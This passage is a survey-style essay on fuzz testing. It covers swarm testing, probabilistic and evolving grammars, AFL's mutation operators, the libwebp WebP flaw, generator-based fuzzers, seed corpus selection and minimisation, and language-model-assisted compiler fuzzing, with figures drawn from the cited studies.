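The default run produced more crashing programs but fewer kinds of crash, so it spent much of the week rediscovering the same bugs. Groce and colleagues counted two crashes of a compiler as distinct only if the compiler printed different messages. That probably undercounts bugs within one version, since many bugs can produce the same generic message, such as "Segmentation fault". It may overcount across versions, because the message for an unfixed bug can contain a different line number in each release. The swarm's lead is slightly larger in the last row of the table, which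 removes this double counting.

Swarm testing also got through more programs, because programs with fewer features are quicker to generate and compile, but the difference in crashes found was still statistically significant when Groce and colleagues adjusted for the number of programs. Regehr reports in *Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out* that the swarm found between 33 and 44 distinct crashes each day, and the default found between 29 and 36.

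Of the 104 crashes, 54 occurred often enough for Groce and colleagues to work out which features mattered. In 42 of these, the absence of some feature made the crash more likely. In one, Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler, crashed while laying out a "packed" structure, a record with no gaps between its fields. Bitfields, which are fields only a few bits wide, suppressed this crash because Clang does not call the faulty function for a structure that contains them.

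Pointers made 33% of the analysed crashes more likely and 41% less likely, so no single setting for pointers could suit both groups. Groce and colleagues had reported about 400 compiler bugs between them, but they admit their intuitions about which features would trigger or suppress bugs "did not serve us well". This is a good argument for selecting features at random rather than relying on expert tuning, at least where nobody knows yet what the bugs are.

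Swarm testing does worse on failures that need many features at once. If a bug needs *k* particular features together, the chance that none of *n* random configurations includes them all is (1 − 1/2^*k*)^*n*. Among 100 configurations, at least one will very probably include any given five features. For a given ten features, the chance is only about 60%, even with 1,000 configurations. Adding the default configuration to the set is an easy remedy, but Groce and colleagues left it out to keep the comparison clean.

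Using a coin toss to decide whether a test includes a feature is also a poor choice when that feature accounts for much of a program's complexity. In one of the file-system experiments, the default settings reached a few pieces of code that the swarm missed. Most of them belonged to "rename", which the file system's main author considered the most complex operation under test. Groce and colleagues suggest including such a feature in more than half of the tests.

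### Learning the odds from examples and past bugs

A tester can derive a grammar's probabilities from sample inputs. *Evolutionary Grammar-Based Fuzzing* (Eberlein, Noller and colleagues, 2020) describes how Pavese and colleagues did this in *Inputs from Hell* (2018). Pavese and colleagues' tool parses the samples with the grammar, counts how often each alternative occurs, and turns the counts into probabilities. The generator uses these to write more inputs like the samples. Pavese and colleagues also inverted the probabilities, so that the generator favours whatever the samples seldom contain. Uncommon inputs are attractive because they exercise code that developers and users have tested less.

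The "euclid" function shows both the appeal of inversion and a weakness. Suppose inverting the grammar swaps the two probabilities in each two-way choice. A number is then 0 with probability 0.96 × 0.91, or about 87%. But the crash also needs a first number that is not 0, and such numbers are now rare. About one input in nine crashes the function, which is far more than the original one in 279 but fewer than with equal odds. A method that favours everything rare may be less effective at finding failures that need both a rare element and a common one.

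Past bugs offer more direct guidance. *History-Guided Configuration Diversification for Compiler Test-Program Generation*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, presents HiCOND, a tool that sets Csmith's 71 options using test results from an older compiler. The researchers ran 20,000 default Csmith programs through GCC 4.3.0, and about 4,000 exposed a bug by giving different results at different levels of optimisation. For each option, HiCOND takes the share of opportunities in which Csmith used the feature, and compares failing programs with passing ones. If the default setting is 50%, and the rates are 60% in failing programs and 52% in passing ones, HiCOND allows settings from 50% to 58%. A search algorithm then looks within these ranges for configurations whose programs differ from one another as much as possible.

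Chen and colleagues ran each method for ten days on each of five later compiler versions. HiCOND found 49 bugs and default Csmith found 28. Chen and colleagues' own implementations of two forms of swarm testing found 21 and 20.

This seems to contradict the week-long experiment on 17 compilers, where the swarm won easily, but it was not a repeat of that experiment. Groce and colleagues switched 19 features on or off and let Csmith use the remaining ones at its usual rates. Chen and colleagues set every option at random, to either 0 or 100% in one version and to any value between them in the other. At 100%, Csmith uses the feature at every opportunity. Chen and colleagues also looked for differences in results, whereas Groce and colleagues counted crashes. The later experiment shows that random settings can be too extreme to help.

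HiCOND's advantage depended on both of its parts. When Chen and colleagues searched for varied configurations without the ranges learned from past bugs, they found 10 bugs. When they picked configurations at random within those ranges, they found 29, about as many as with the default configuration.

Even so, each method found bugs that all the others missed: 30 for HiCOND, 9 for the default, and 12 and 10 for the two forms of swarm testing. A method that learns from past failures makes programs that resemble them more likely, and therefore makes other programs less likely. HiCOND's ranges carried over from GCC to LLVM, which suggests that the two compilers share some weaknesses, but its results give no reason to expect that it would help find failures that look nothing like earlier ones.

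### Adjusting the odds during the search

Eberlein and colleagues extended Pavese and colleagues' tool to keep relearning its probabilities as it runs. Their version, EvoGFuzz, generates 100 inputs, runs the target on each and scores them. An input that makes the target throw an exception (an error signal that interrupts normal execution) gets the highest possible score. Other inputs score higher if they took many grammar steps to generate relative to their length, which favours nested structures over long strings. EvoGFuzz learns new probabilities from the best inputs, replaces the probabilities of one randomly chosen rule with random values, and starts again.

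EvoGFuzz was compared with the older mode, which imitates the samples, on ten programs that read JSON, JavaScript or CSS (the language for styling web pages), in ten-minute runs repeated 30 times. EvoGFuzz triggered 11 types of exception, including all six that the older mode triggered. On most of the JSON programs, the older mode stopped reaching new code after about ten seconds, so running it longer with the same probabilities would probably have helped little.

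An exception type is only a rough indicator of a bug. One of the five additional types was a syntax error, which is a fault only if the input was valid. Eberlein and colleagues also did not compare EvoGFuzz with the inverted mode, which is meant to produce uncommon inputs.

FdLoop, the tool that Kirschner and Soremekun introduce alongside the "euclid" example, works in a similar loop but lets the tester choose the goal: exceptions, code coverage, running time, or a measure of how many parts of the grammar each function of the program has processed. On 20 Java programs, with exceptions as the goal, it triggered 40 unique exceptions with 250 generated inputs per program, compared with 15 for the 500 real files from which it had learned its starting probabilities. Kirschner and Soremekun report that FdLoop was up to twice as effective as EvoGFuzz at causing errors. Changes to the probabilities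 don't account for all of this, because FdLoop also alters finished inputs directly, by flipping single bits and swapping parts.

A probabilistic grammar also makes each choice independently of the others, and no choice of weights can change this. In SQL, the database query language, a HAVING clause is more likely in a query that also has GROUP BY. *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of sample queries in which 11% contained GROUP and 6% contained HAVING. If the two were independent, about one query in 150 would contain both. If every HAVING came with a GROUP, about one in 17 would. A model that ignores the connection will therefore trigger a bug that needs both clauses much less often.

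ExplainFuzz replaces the probabilistic grammar with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can give the same rule different probabilities in different parts of an input. The tester can also require every input to contain a particular token, such as JOIN, and the circuit adjusts the remaining probabilities accordingly. But the circuit cannot generate inputs longer than a fixed maximum, which was 35 tokens for SQL in the experiment on how well the circuit modelled its samples.

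Baiget and colleagues compared ExplainFuzz with Grammarinator, a fuzzer that alters sample inputs while following the grammar. They wrote 15 artificial bugs for SQL and ten for XML, a format for structured documents. On average, Grammarinator triggered 35.3% of the SQL bugs and ExplainFuzz 39.7%. For XML, the averages were 10% and 82.5%. Requiring ExplainFuzz's inputs to contain chosen tokens raised its rates to about 63% for SQL and 100% for XML.

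Most of the gain in SQL thus came from a person naming a token to target. The artificial bugs also suit this approach, since each SQL bug required certain tokens in a certain order. The experiment shows that ExplainFuzz can steer towards a combination that somebody already suspects, but it gives much less evidence about whether ExplainFuzz can find bugs nobody has thought of.

### Why new odds add no new inputs

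Regehr points out that swarm testing yields no test cases the old generator could not already produce. The same holds for any method that only changes the weights of a grammar. If every weight is above zero before and after the change, every derivation keeps a positive probability, so the grammar can generate the same inputs as before. If the change sets some weights to zero, the set of possible inputs can only shrink. No weighting could have led Csmith to the bug in Microsoft's compiler that needed an access far outside an array, because Csmith has no rule that generates such an access.

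Some of these methods shrink the set of inputs that can be generated, often without the tester noticing. In the week-long test of 17 compilers, each configuration had one chance in 524,288 of keeping all 19 features. With 1,000 fixed configurations, the chance that any of them could produce a program with every feature was only about one in 500. Drawing a new configuration for each test avoids this problem, and Groce and colleagues think it may be the best practice where it is feasible.

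A grammar whose probabilities are learned from samples has the same problem, because it gives zero probability to any alternative that never occurs in them. EvoGFuzz can restore such an alternative because the random values it assigns to a rule are always above zero. ExplainFuzz lets users require a token, but this cannot restore the alternative, because the calculation divides by the token's current probability and is undefined when that probability is zero.

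FdLoop can produce inputs outside its grammar, but only by changing finished inputs. In Kirschner and Soremekun's example, it flips one bit of the 4 in euclid(21,4) and gets euclid(21,0), which crashes the function. The grammar can also generate that input, though rarely. Flipping a different bit would have turned the 4 into the letter t, which this grammar cannot produce under any weighting.

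## How mutation operators limit the distance a search travels

Many fuzzers have no grammar and create new inputs only by altering earlier ones, which is also how FdLoop got outside its grammar. How far they get from their seeds depends on what one alteration can change and which altered inputs they keep.

### The edits AFL makes

AFL treats every input as a string of bytes, whatever its format. Some of its operators flip bits, add small numbers to integers, or overwrite part of the file with a value from a built-in list of numbers that often cause trouble, such as −1 and the largest number an integer can hold. Others insert, delete or copy whole blocks. Splicing joins part of one input to part of another.

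*On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) describes how AFL++, the community-maintained successor to AFL, applies such operators in a deterministic stage, then a havoc stage, then a splicing stage. The deterministic stage works through the seed in order, for instance flipping each bit in turn. The havoc stage chooses how many edits to make, draws that many operators from a set of 32 with fixed probabilities, and applies them one after another before running the target.

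The havoc stage is the most effective of the three. In 2022, Jiang, Xiang and colleagues found that havoc alone reached more code than most of the complete fuzzers they studied. AFL++ now leaves splicing off by default because research showed it to be counterproductive, but switches it back on after two passes through the queue without finding anything new.

AFL++ adds an altered input to its queue when the input makes the program move between two pieces of code in a new way. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, such inputs supplement earlier finds and do not automatically replace them, so the search can develop several incompatible features of a file format side by side. The edits accumulate, and after hundreds of rounds an input may have nothing in common with the seed.

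### What stacked edits can reach in principle

A long enough series of edits can turn almost any short file into almost any other. One common operator overwrites a random byte with a random value, so five of these edits can turn "hello" into any other five-character string. Insertions and deletions can change the length.

The probabilities are tiny, however. Suppose that a stack has exactly five edits, that all 32 operators are equally likely, and that the target string differs from "hello" in every position. Each edit must use the overwriting operator, land on a position that is still wrong, and choose the right value out of 256. The edits can fix the five positions in any of 120 orders, so the chance is 120/(32 × 5 × 256)^5, or about one in 10^21. At a thousand inputs a second, the average wait is some 30 billion years. Generating all five bytes at random would find the string in an average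 of only 35 years, the same as for the calculator's forty brackets. Other combinations of operators could also produce the string, but the wait would still be impractically long.

A tester learns almost nothing from knowing that a byte-level fuzzer can in principle reach a file, because the fuzzer needs a path of small steps from a seed to the failure. Each step also has to change the recorded coverage.

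### Comparing four bytes at once or one at a time

Suppose a program reads four bytes at a known position and continues only if they match a fixed value. If it compares all four at once, a guess with three correct bytes runs the same code as a guess with none, so the fuzzer cannot use partial matches to find the full value. A random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries, as it does for a Linux driver's command number. At a thousand tries a second, a match takes about 50 days on average.

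Now suppose the program accepts the same inputs but compares one byte at a time, going on to the next only if the current one matches. Each match runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps the input and works on the next byte. It needs an average of 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 for all four, which takes about a second.

These figures assume that every edit hits the right bytes. If edits land at random in a 1,000-byte file, both waits grow about a thousandfold, to 17 minutes for the byte-by-byte check and 136 years for the other. A check against −1 would be much easier to pass in either case, because AFL's built-in list contains that value.

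One of three common ways testers get past such checks is to supply a dictionary, a list of strings for the fuzzer to insert whole. *AFL dictionary for JPEG images*, by AFL's creator Michal Zalewski, has 14 entries: two header labels and twelve two-byte markers that introduce parts of the file. Zalewski knew the format, and a dictionary can include only the strings its writer knows. AFL also inserts just one dictionary word per mutation, as *Token-Level Fuzzing* points out, and may put it in the middle of another word.

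Testers can also compile the target so that each long comparison becomes a series of one-byte comparisons. This cuts the 4.3 billion tries to about 1,024, and testers don't need to know the value in advance. They can instead have the fuzzer log both sides of each comparison as the program runs. If one side appears in the input, the fuzzer replaces it with the other and may pass the check in a few tries. This replacement works less well if the program transforms the bytes before comparing them, because the logged value may not appear in the input.

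### A JPEG image grown from the word "hello"

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*, Zalewski (2014) ran AFL on djpeg, a small program that reads JPEG images, starting from a text file containing only "hello". AFL had no information about image formats, and Zalewski set no special options. Djpeg rejected the file at once because it began with the wrong bytes.

Within about a millisecond, AFL had replaced the first byte with −1, which is stored in a single byte as hexadecimal ff, the value that begins every JPEG file. Djpeg printed the same kind of rejection as before, but it had run slightly different code, so AFL kept the input. A combination of 16 edits then set the second byte correctly, and djpeg now reported that the file ended too soon.

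Over several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, AFL assembled the tables and markers that a JPEG needs. The first valid image appeared after about six hours on an eight-core machine. It was blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. AFL used it as a seed and quickly produced many varied images.

The experiment worked because djpeg checks a file in small steps and runs new code each time a check passes. AFL's built-in list supplied the first byte, but finding it by random search would have taken little longer. Zalewski noted that AFL gets no sign of progress when a program compares a long password with the input in a single operation. He expected AFL to have less success generating PNG images or non-trivial web pages from such a poor seed.

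### The flaw in libwebp

In September 2023 Google released an urgent fix for CVE-2023-4863, a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in libwebp, the library that Chrome and many other programs use to read WebP images. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, had tested libwebp for years without finding the flaw. Ben Hawkes, a security researcher formerly at Google, examined OSS-Fuzz's coverage records in Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* and found that the service had tested the relevant part of the library extensively.

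WebP's lossless format saves space by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. Each file describes its codes, and the decoder builds five lookup tables from the descriptions. Libwebp reserved a fixed amount of memory for these tables, enough for the largest tables a valid file could require. But the decoder wrote each table into this memory before it had finished checking that the description was valid.

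To trigger the flaw, a file had to describe four valid tables of the maximum size, which filled the reserved memory, followed by an invalid fifth table of a very specific shape. The decoder would then write past the end of that memory before rejecting the file. According to Hawkes, one wrong bit at any stage would make the decoder report an error and stop harmlessly.

Coverage feedback could not guide a fuzzer towards such a file. Building a large table runs much the same code as building a medium-sized one, so a fuzzer usually discards an input that makes a table only slightly larger than its parent did. The calculator search discarded its second level of brackets for the same reason. Splitting or copying comparisons did not help either, because the decoder never compared the size of the tables with the memory available. Libwebp therefore had no intermediate checks leading towards the overflow,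 unlike djpeg, whose checks marked each step towards a valid image.

In SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, the lead developer of AFL++ describes testing whether the fuzzer could find the flaw. Several copies of AFL++, run in parallel with different settings, including split and logged comparisons, found no crash in three days. When the developer added a seed that contained two-thirds of the necessary tables, AFL++ still needed about 40 hours to find the flaw. An earlier version of the article had reported that AFL++ found the flaw unaided, but the seeds had accidentally included a partly corrupted file.

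SRLabs estimates that an unaided fuzzer would have to guess about 20 bytes with very specific values. The chance of randomly guessing any given combination of 20 bytes is about 1 in 10^48. Hawkes found that many different files trigger the overflow, so the real odds are better, but still far too low for random guessing to work.

The three-day test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer saved time by collecting coverage only from selected functions. The published list omits the functions that build the tables, so AFL++ may have had less feedback than usual in the code that mattered most. But OSS-Fuzz had no such restriction and also missed the flaw. Two of its seven harnesses crashed when SRLabs gave them a file that triggers the flaw, so the harnesses were not the obstacle. Google later released a fuzzer just for the table-building code, but it did not find the flaw either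 when Hawkes ran it for a while. He suspects that whoever discovered the flaw did so by reading the code.

### Editing trees instead of bytes

How far an edit moves an input depends on the unit the edit changes. If a byte-level fuzzer testing a calculator replaces the closing bracket in (7 + 2) × 3 with a letter, the calculator rejects the result. A tree-level fuzzer uses a grammar to parse the input into a tree, in which 7 + 2 is one branch. It can then replace the whole branch with another expression, and the brackets around it still match.

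Such an edit can alter many bytes at once without breaking the syntax. In the calculator's grammar, for example, a tree-level operator could replace the 7 in (7) with a copy of the whole input, giving ((7)). Repeating this gives four levels of brackets, and six edits in total give 64, which is more than the 40 needed to crash the program, whereas adding one pair of brackets at a time took forty edits.

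The fuzzer Superion adds tree-level operators to AFL and also uses the grammar to trim inputs. Tree-level edits suit bugs that need a new arrangement of valid parts. A search that used only these edits could never produce the misplaced equals sign that exposed the bug in Edge's parser, because every result still follows the grammar. Nautilus, another fuzzer that edits trees, also alters the bytes of the finished text, so it can produce inputs that break the grammar. Token-level fuzzing falls between byte-level and tree-level editing.

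### Editing a generator's random choices

A fuzzer can also combine mutation with a handwritten generator. The generator reads its choices from a stored string of bytes instead of drawing fresh random numbers. The fuzzer alters these bytes and runs the generator again, so every result is an input the generator could produce. Zest, a fuzzer for Java programs, made this method popular.

A small change to the bytes often does not make the hoped-for small change to the input. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing (Registered Report)* with a generator of binary trees, in which each node has up to two children. For each node, the generator reads a byte to decide whether to create a left child and, if so, creates that child with all its descendants before reading on. It then does the same for the right child, and finally reads a byte for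 the node's value.

The generator turns one 12-byte string into a tree of four nodes. If the fuzzer changes the first byte from 1 to 0, the root loses its left child. The second byte, which used to describe that child, now determines whether the root has a right child, and every later byte also takes on a new role. The new tree has two nodes with different values, and the generator never reads the last six bytes. Li and colleagues call this the havoc effect, after AFL's havoc stage.

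The researchers tested the consequences with two small functions that report an error if a tree's root has no children. One checks for a left child first, and the other checks for a right child first. Zest had a million tries at each function in each of 1,000 repetitions. It always reached the error in the function that checks the left child first, but reached the error in the other function in only 79% of repetitions. In that second function, the search can save a tree with no right child, but removing the left child afterwards changes how the generator reads the rest of the bytes, so a right child may reappear.

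The 79% is surprisingly low, because the generator as printed gives the root no children a quarter of the time when it is given fresh random bytes. Either building on saved trees made an easy target harder to reach, or the experiment differed from the printed example.

EI, an alternative to Zest in the same testing framework, records where in the generator each byte was used, so if an edit removes the left child, the right child keeps its own bytes. EI reached the error every time in both functions. In tests on Closure, a JavaScript compiler, it also reached code that Zest missed. Reaching that code required adding an "if" statement to a function while keeping a later call to that function.

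These advantages made little difference to EI's total coverage of Closure. Li and colleagues ran each fuzzer for 24 hours and repeated each run 20 times:

| Fuzzer | How it changes the generator's choices | Average branches reached | Average inputs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zest | Alters bytes at random | 24,203 | 5.5 million |
| EI | Alters a byte and keeps the others in their places | 24,252 | 5.6 million |
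| Zeugma | Also exchanges matching pieces between inputs | 24,990 | 10.4 million |
| BeDivFuzz, basic version | Treats choices of structure and of values separately | 23,809 | 4.7 million |
| BeDivFuzz, with feedback on new structures | As above | 23,574 | 5.0 million |

The difference between EI and Zest was not statistically significant. Zeugma did significantly better than both, but it also ran nearly twice as many inputs, so its lead may be due as much to speed as to its edits.

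Li and colleagues also measured how many characters changed between each parent input and its offspring. For Closure and Rhino, which both process JavaScript, most changes were either very small or very large. The inputs that Zest saved for Closure tended to be the less altered ones. For two programs that read JSON, large changes were more common among the saved inputs than among all inputs. *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing* (2026), a full study of seven Java programs, found that methods that make more careful edits can significantly increase coverage but slow the fuzzer down considerably. The paradox in its title is that edits that destroy most of an input still contribute useful inputs to the search.

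Another approach is to choose more carefully which bytes to alter. *Generator-Based Fuzzers with Type-Based Targeted Mutation* (2024) describes a fuzzer that favours altering the bytes used to generate the types of object that influence code it has not yet reached. It reached one hard-to-reach line of code in 14 of 20 runs, while the unmodified fuzzer reached it in 7 of 20. This result is promising, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one of every 18 such comparisons.

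How much such mutation helps depends on the generator. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye (2026) tested handwritten generators for seven Java libraries, with and without Zest's mutation and coverage feedback. Mutation and feedback raised branch coverage by an average of 40%, but most of that came from a 229% gain on one library for compressed files. The average gain for the other six was 8% or 9%. The generator for the compressed files wrote purely random bytes, so the search had to build the format's header and tables itself, much as AFL had built a JPEG.

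Vikram and Padhye also had AI coding agents write generators after reading each library's source code. With these generators, mutation and feedback made no significant difference on any library. On most libraries, the agents' generators matched or exceeded the coverage of the handwritten ones, so there was less for mutation to add. But on BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs, the agents' generators reached 54% less coverage than the handwritten one, and mutation did not close the gap. They assembled files byte by byte, and the parser often rejected the results early. The handwritten generator used BCEL's own functions for building valid files. Mutation alters the choices fed to a generator, not its code, so it could not make the agents' generators use those functions.

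## How the seed corpus shapes what is found

A fuzzer that alters existing inputs explores outwards from its seeds. AFL produced a JPEG starting from the word "hello", but AFL++ found the libwebp flaw only when given a partly built seed. The choice of seeds largely determines which inputs a search can reach in a day or a week.

Seeds also give a fuzzer examples of a format's structure, so nobody has to write that structure down. A real PDF contains fonts, page lists and compressed images, and most of these survive when a fuzzer changes a few bytes. *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of seeds on readelf, a program that prints the structure of compiled Linux programs. When AFLFast, a variant of AFL, started from a string of printable characters, it reached less than 1% of readelf's code in ten hours. From one valid file it reached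 about 38%. AFL++ reached about 60% from 366 files selected from a collection of 104,737. An earlier comparison of fuzzers had used only the printable characters as a seed, which made AFLFast look much weaker than it is with a sensible seed.

### Where seeds come from

Ben Hawkes's *How to Build a Fuzzing Corpus* (Isosceles) lists three ways to collect seeds. Testers can create files with every authoring tool and option they can find, reuse files from test suites and bug reports, or download files from the web. Google's standard approach was to take files from its own web index and keep only those that made the program under test run code that no earlier file had reached.

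Each of these methods has its own bias. An authoring tool writes only the features its developers support, and normally writes them correctly. Bug reports contain files that have already made a program misbehave, but such files are few. Files from the web vary enormously, but most are ones that somebody's software could open. Testers also discard large files, because most changes to a large file land in places that don't matter. Herrera and colleagues dropped everything above 300 KiB, so their search started further from any bug that needs a larger file.

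Many projects supply few seeds or none. When Herrera and colleagues looked at OSS-Fuzz, 135 of its 363 projects came with an initial corpus, and the median corpus had 36 files. The largest corpus, for the network monitor Suricata, had 62,726 files. Half of those were exact copies of other files. AFL's tool for shrinking a corpus, afl-cmin, then reduced the other half to 145 files.

### How minimisation works and what it discards

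Corpus minimisation looks for the smallest set of seeds that runs all the code the full collection runs. This is the set cover problem. Each seed corresponds to the set of code features it exercises, such as jumps between two pieces of code, and the task is to choose the fewest seeds whose sets together contain every feature.

Suppose a tester has four seeds for a calculator. The seed (1 + 2) × 3 runs the code for brackets, addition and multiplication. The seed 1.5 + 2 runs the code for addition and decimals. The last two, 7 + 2 and 999999998 + 1, run only the code for addition. A common greedy method takes the seed that covers the most code, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most new code. It picks (1 + 2) × 3, then 1.5 + 2, and stops because these two run all the code that the four seeds run.

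Suppose the calculator crashes when a sum has more than nine digits. A single edit to the discarded seed 999999998 + 1, changing the 1 to a 2, would have triggered the crash. The minimiser treated that seed as a duplicate because it ran the same code as 7 + 2.

Finding the smallest set of seeds is computationally hard in general, so most tools approximate it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RandSet* that the greedy method keeps at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* times as many seeds as the smallest set, where *m* is the number of features. For 10,000 features, that limit is about 9.8 times. The results are usually much closer to the smallest set. Herrera and colleagues wrote OptiMin, which finds an exact solution, and the greedy tool Minset kept only five more seeds than OptiMin on average.

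How a minimisation tool defines a duplicate matters more than the algorithm it uses. Minset ignores how many times a seed runs a piece of code, so it treats a calculator input with thirty nested brackets as a duplicate of an input with one. Afl-cmin sorts the counts into coarse ranges and would probably keep both. Its corpora were on average eight times as large as Minset's. From 99,986 PDF files, Minset kept 237 and afl-cmin kept 2,273. But even afl-cmin would discard 999999998 + 1, because it counts how often code runs and ignores the values the code handles. Herrera and colleagues call minimisation by code coverage a form of lossy compression.

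### Experiments on the choice of seeds

In *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing*, Rebert, Cha and colleagues (2014) compared six algorithms for selecting seeds, using more than 650 CPU-days. They found 240 bugs in eight applications and report that the choice of algorithm can greatly increase the number of bugs found. They also warn that the selection strategies in Peach, an established fuzzer, may do no better than picking seeds at random.

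According to Herrera and colleagues, an algorithm based on Peach's tool, which does not compute a close approximation to the smallest set, found the most bugs in that study. A different algorithm shrank corpora the most. This result fits poorly with the warning about Peach, but it suggests that a smaller corpus is not necessarily better.

Seeds can also change the result of a comparison between fuzzers. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* describes tests of AFL and AFLFast on nm, a program that lists the names used in compiled code. From an empty seed, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs. From a small non-empty seed, it found 24 and AFL found 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A researcher who tried only the second seed would have concluded that AFLFast was no better than AFL on this program.

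These figures count crashing inputs, and many inputs can trigger the same bug. In cxxfilt, another program in the study, nine fixes accounted for all 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's method had classed as distinct. The thousand crashes in nm could therefore come from a few bugs. They still show that the seed changed what AFLFast spent its time on. Most of the 32 fuzzing papers surveyed in the study treated the choice of seeds casually and gave no details.

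Herrera and colleagues' main experiment used more than 33 CPU-years. They downloaded files in 14 formats and kept about a million after removing copies and large files. They fuzzed programs from two benchmark suites, Magma and the Google Fuzzer Test Suite, and six popular open-source programs. Each combination of fuzzer, program and starting corpus ran 30 times for 18 hours. The starting corpus was the full download, one of four minimised versions of it, the seeds supplied with the benchmark, or an "empty" seed. For eight of the formats, the "empty" seed was a small handmade file with just enough bytes to pass the first checks.

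Minimised corpora did best overall, with no significant difference between the tools that produced them. Fuzzing from the full downloaded corpus was often too slow to be useful. For guetzli, a JPEG compressor, AFL ran fewer than one input per second from the full corpus, so in 18 hours it could not try all 120,000 seeds once, let alone alter any of them.

The empty seed covered about half as much code as the others on average, but it found 41 bugs and was the fastest or joint fastest to find 21 of them. It did especially well on SoX, an audio program. Herrera and colleagues suspect that many of these bugs are shallow, meaning that a fuzzer can reach them without building much valid structure. They recommend a separate run from an empty seed where possible, to find such bugs quickly.

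One bug in libtiff, a library for TIFF images, was easier to find from an empty seed than from a corpus of valid files. A TIFF file contains a chain of directories, each pointing to the next, and the program never finishes if the chain loops back on itself. AFL found this bug in 11 of 30 runs from the empty seed, never from the full download or Minset's corpus, and only once from each of the other minimised corpora. All the TIFF files in the minimised corpora already contained directories, and Herrera and colleagues suspect that altering them mostly broke the chain, so the program rejected the file. From the empty seed, AFL could build a malformed chain from scratch.

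### Bugs found from only one kind of corpus

The published results for the two benchmark suites list 35 bugs, not counting six entries that are only places in the code for a fuzzer to reach. Fuzzers found eight of the 35 from only one kind of starting corpus each, counting the four minimised versions as one kind.

| Starting corpus | Bugs found from no other kind of corpus | Programs |
|---|---|---|
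| Empty seed | 1 | libpng |
| Seeds supplied with the benchmark | 3 | php-exif (2), poppler (1) |
| Minimised download | 4 | poppler (3), libxml2 (1) |
| Full download | 0 | None |

Not all eight are equally good evidence. Two of the bugs in php-exif, the part of PHP that reads the data cameras store in photographs, needed no search because the benchmark's seeds included regression tests for them. These are files that developers keep to check that an old fault has not returned. AFL accepted them as ordinary seeds because Magma's default settings did not turn the faults into crashes. The 120,000 downloaded JPEGs contained so little variety in camera data that every minimiser reduced them to two files, and no run from any version of that collection found either bug.

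The third bug in that row, in the PDF reader poppler, is more informative. AFL found it from the benchmark's 392 PDFs in 6.2 hours on average, counting a run that missed it as 18 hours. No run from any other corpus found it. One of the poppler bugs in the next row was found from all four minimised corpora and from no other corpus, and seven fuzzers in an earlier evaluation of Magma had missed it. The full download was not a meaningful comparison here, because neither fuzzer got through all the PDFs once.

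The remaining four bugs had average times above 17.5 hours out of 18, so they turned up rarely or very late. The libpng bug averaged 17.96 hours, which would be consistent with only one run finding it, about an hour before the end. More runs might have found these bugs with other corpora too. The benchmark also supplied no seeds for the version of libxml2 in the table, so one comparison is missing.

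A different bug in libxml2, a library that reads XML, gives the clearest evidence that minimisation can discard something useful. AFL found the bug in 8.7 hours on average when it started from the full download of 79,032 XML files, and it also found the bug from the benchmark's own seeds. None of the 240 runs that started from the four minimised versions of that download found it. Minimisation normally makes a search faster, so speed cannot explain this result. The discarded files presumably contained data that brought the search close to the bug, even though the remaining files exercised all the same code.

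### Reducing the corpus while the search runs

A fuzzer's queue grows as it finds new inputs, sometimes from hundreds of seeds to tens of thousands, which makes it harder to pick a promising one. Xie and colleagues argue that repeatedly minimising the queue would help little, because a deterministic tool returns much the same subset each time and the fuzzer keeps selecting the same few seeds. A built-in routine in AFL++ marks a favoured subset, but they found that on one benchmark AFL++ chose from the whole queue instead in more than 98% of its selections.

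RandSet chooses a new random subset of the queue each round, and the subset always covers everything the whole queue covers. In the calculator example, it could pick 999999998 + 1 first and then add the seeds with brackets and decimals, so 999999998 + 1 would be used occasionally instead of being dropped for good.

RandSet's subsets contained about 4% of the queue on one group of programs and 6% on FuzzBench, Google's benchmark for fuzzers. Adding RandSet to AFL++ raised code coverage by 16.6% on the first group but only by up to 3.6% on FuzzBench. On Magma, RandSet triggered up to seven more known bugs than the best existing fuzzer. But RandSet can only select inputs that are already in the queue, so it can't recover an altered input that AFL++ discarded because it ran no new code.

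### Building new tests from old bugs

Old bug reports are attractive seeds because they show where a program has been weak before. *FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes such reports apart and recombines the pieces. It uses a language model to describe, for each of 18,158 resolved GCC bugs, what the triggering program needed to expose the bug. This gave 74,362 "features", about four per bug. Each feature is a short description, such as an array index that exceeds the array's bounds, with example code.

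To produce a test, FeatureFuzz usually picks two features at random. A small model, trained on groups of features that had occurred together in real bugs, adds more features to link them. A larger model then writes a C or C++ program meant to contain them all. If the program makes the compiler run code it had not run before, FeatureFuzz queues the added features for later use.

FeatureFuzz generated a program that crashes GCC 15.2 because it combines four features: a condition that reads from an array, an index outside that array, a jump to the address of a function, and the location of that jump inside a branch of the condition. A fuzzer that makes one small change at a time would have to assemble all four without breaking any of them.

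He and colleagues compared FeatureFuzz with six other tools on GCC 13 and LLVM 18, running each tool five times on each compiler for 24 hours.

| Fuzzer | How it produces programs | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureFuzz | Combines features of old GCC bugs | 167 |
| MetaMut | Alters programs from GCC's test suite | 60 |
| SFT | Writes programs with a model trained on those that triggered old GCC bugs | 48 |
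| Fuzz4All | Writes and alters programs with a general language model | 12 |
| Mut4All | Alters programs from GCC's test suite, with operators derived from bug reports | 11 |
| YARPGen | Writes programs from handwritten rules | 0 |
| LegoFuzz | Joins functions with the help of a language model | 0 |

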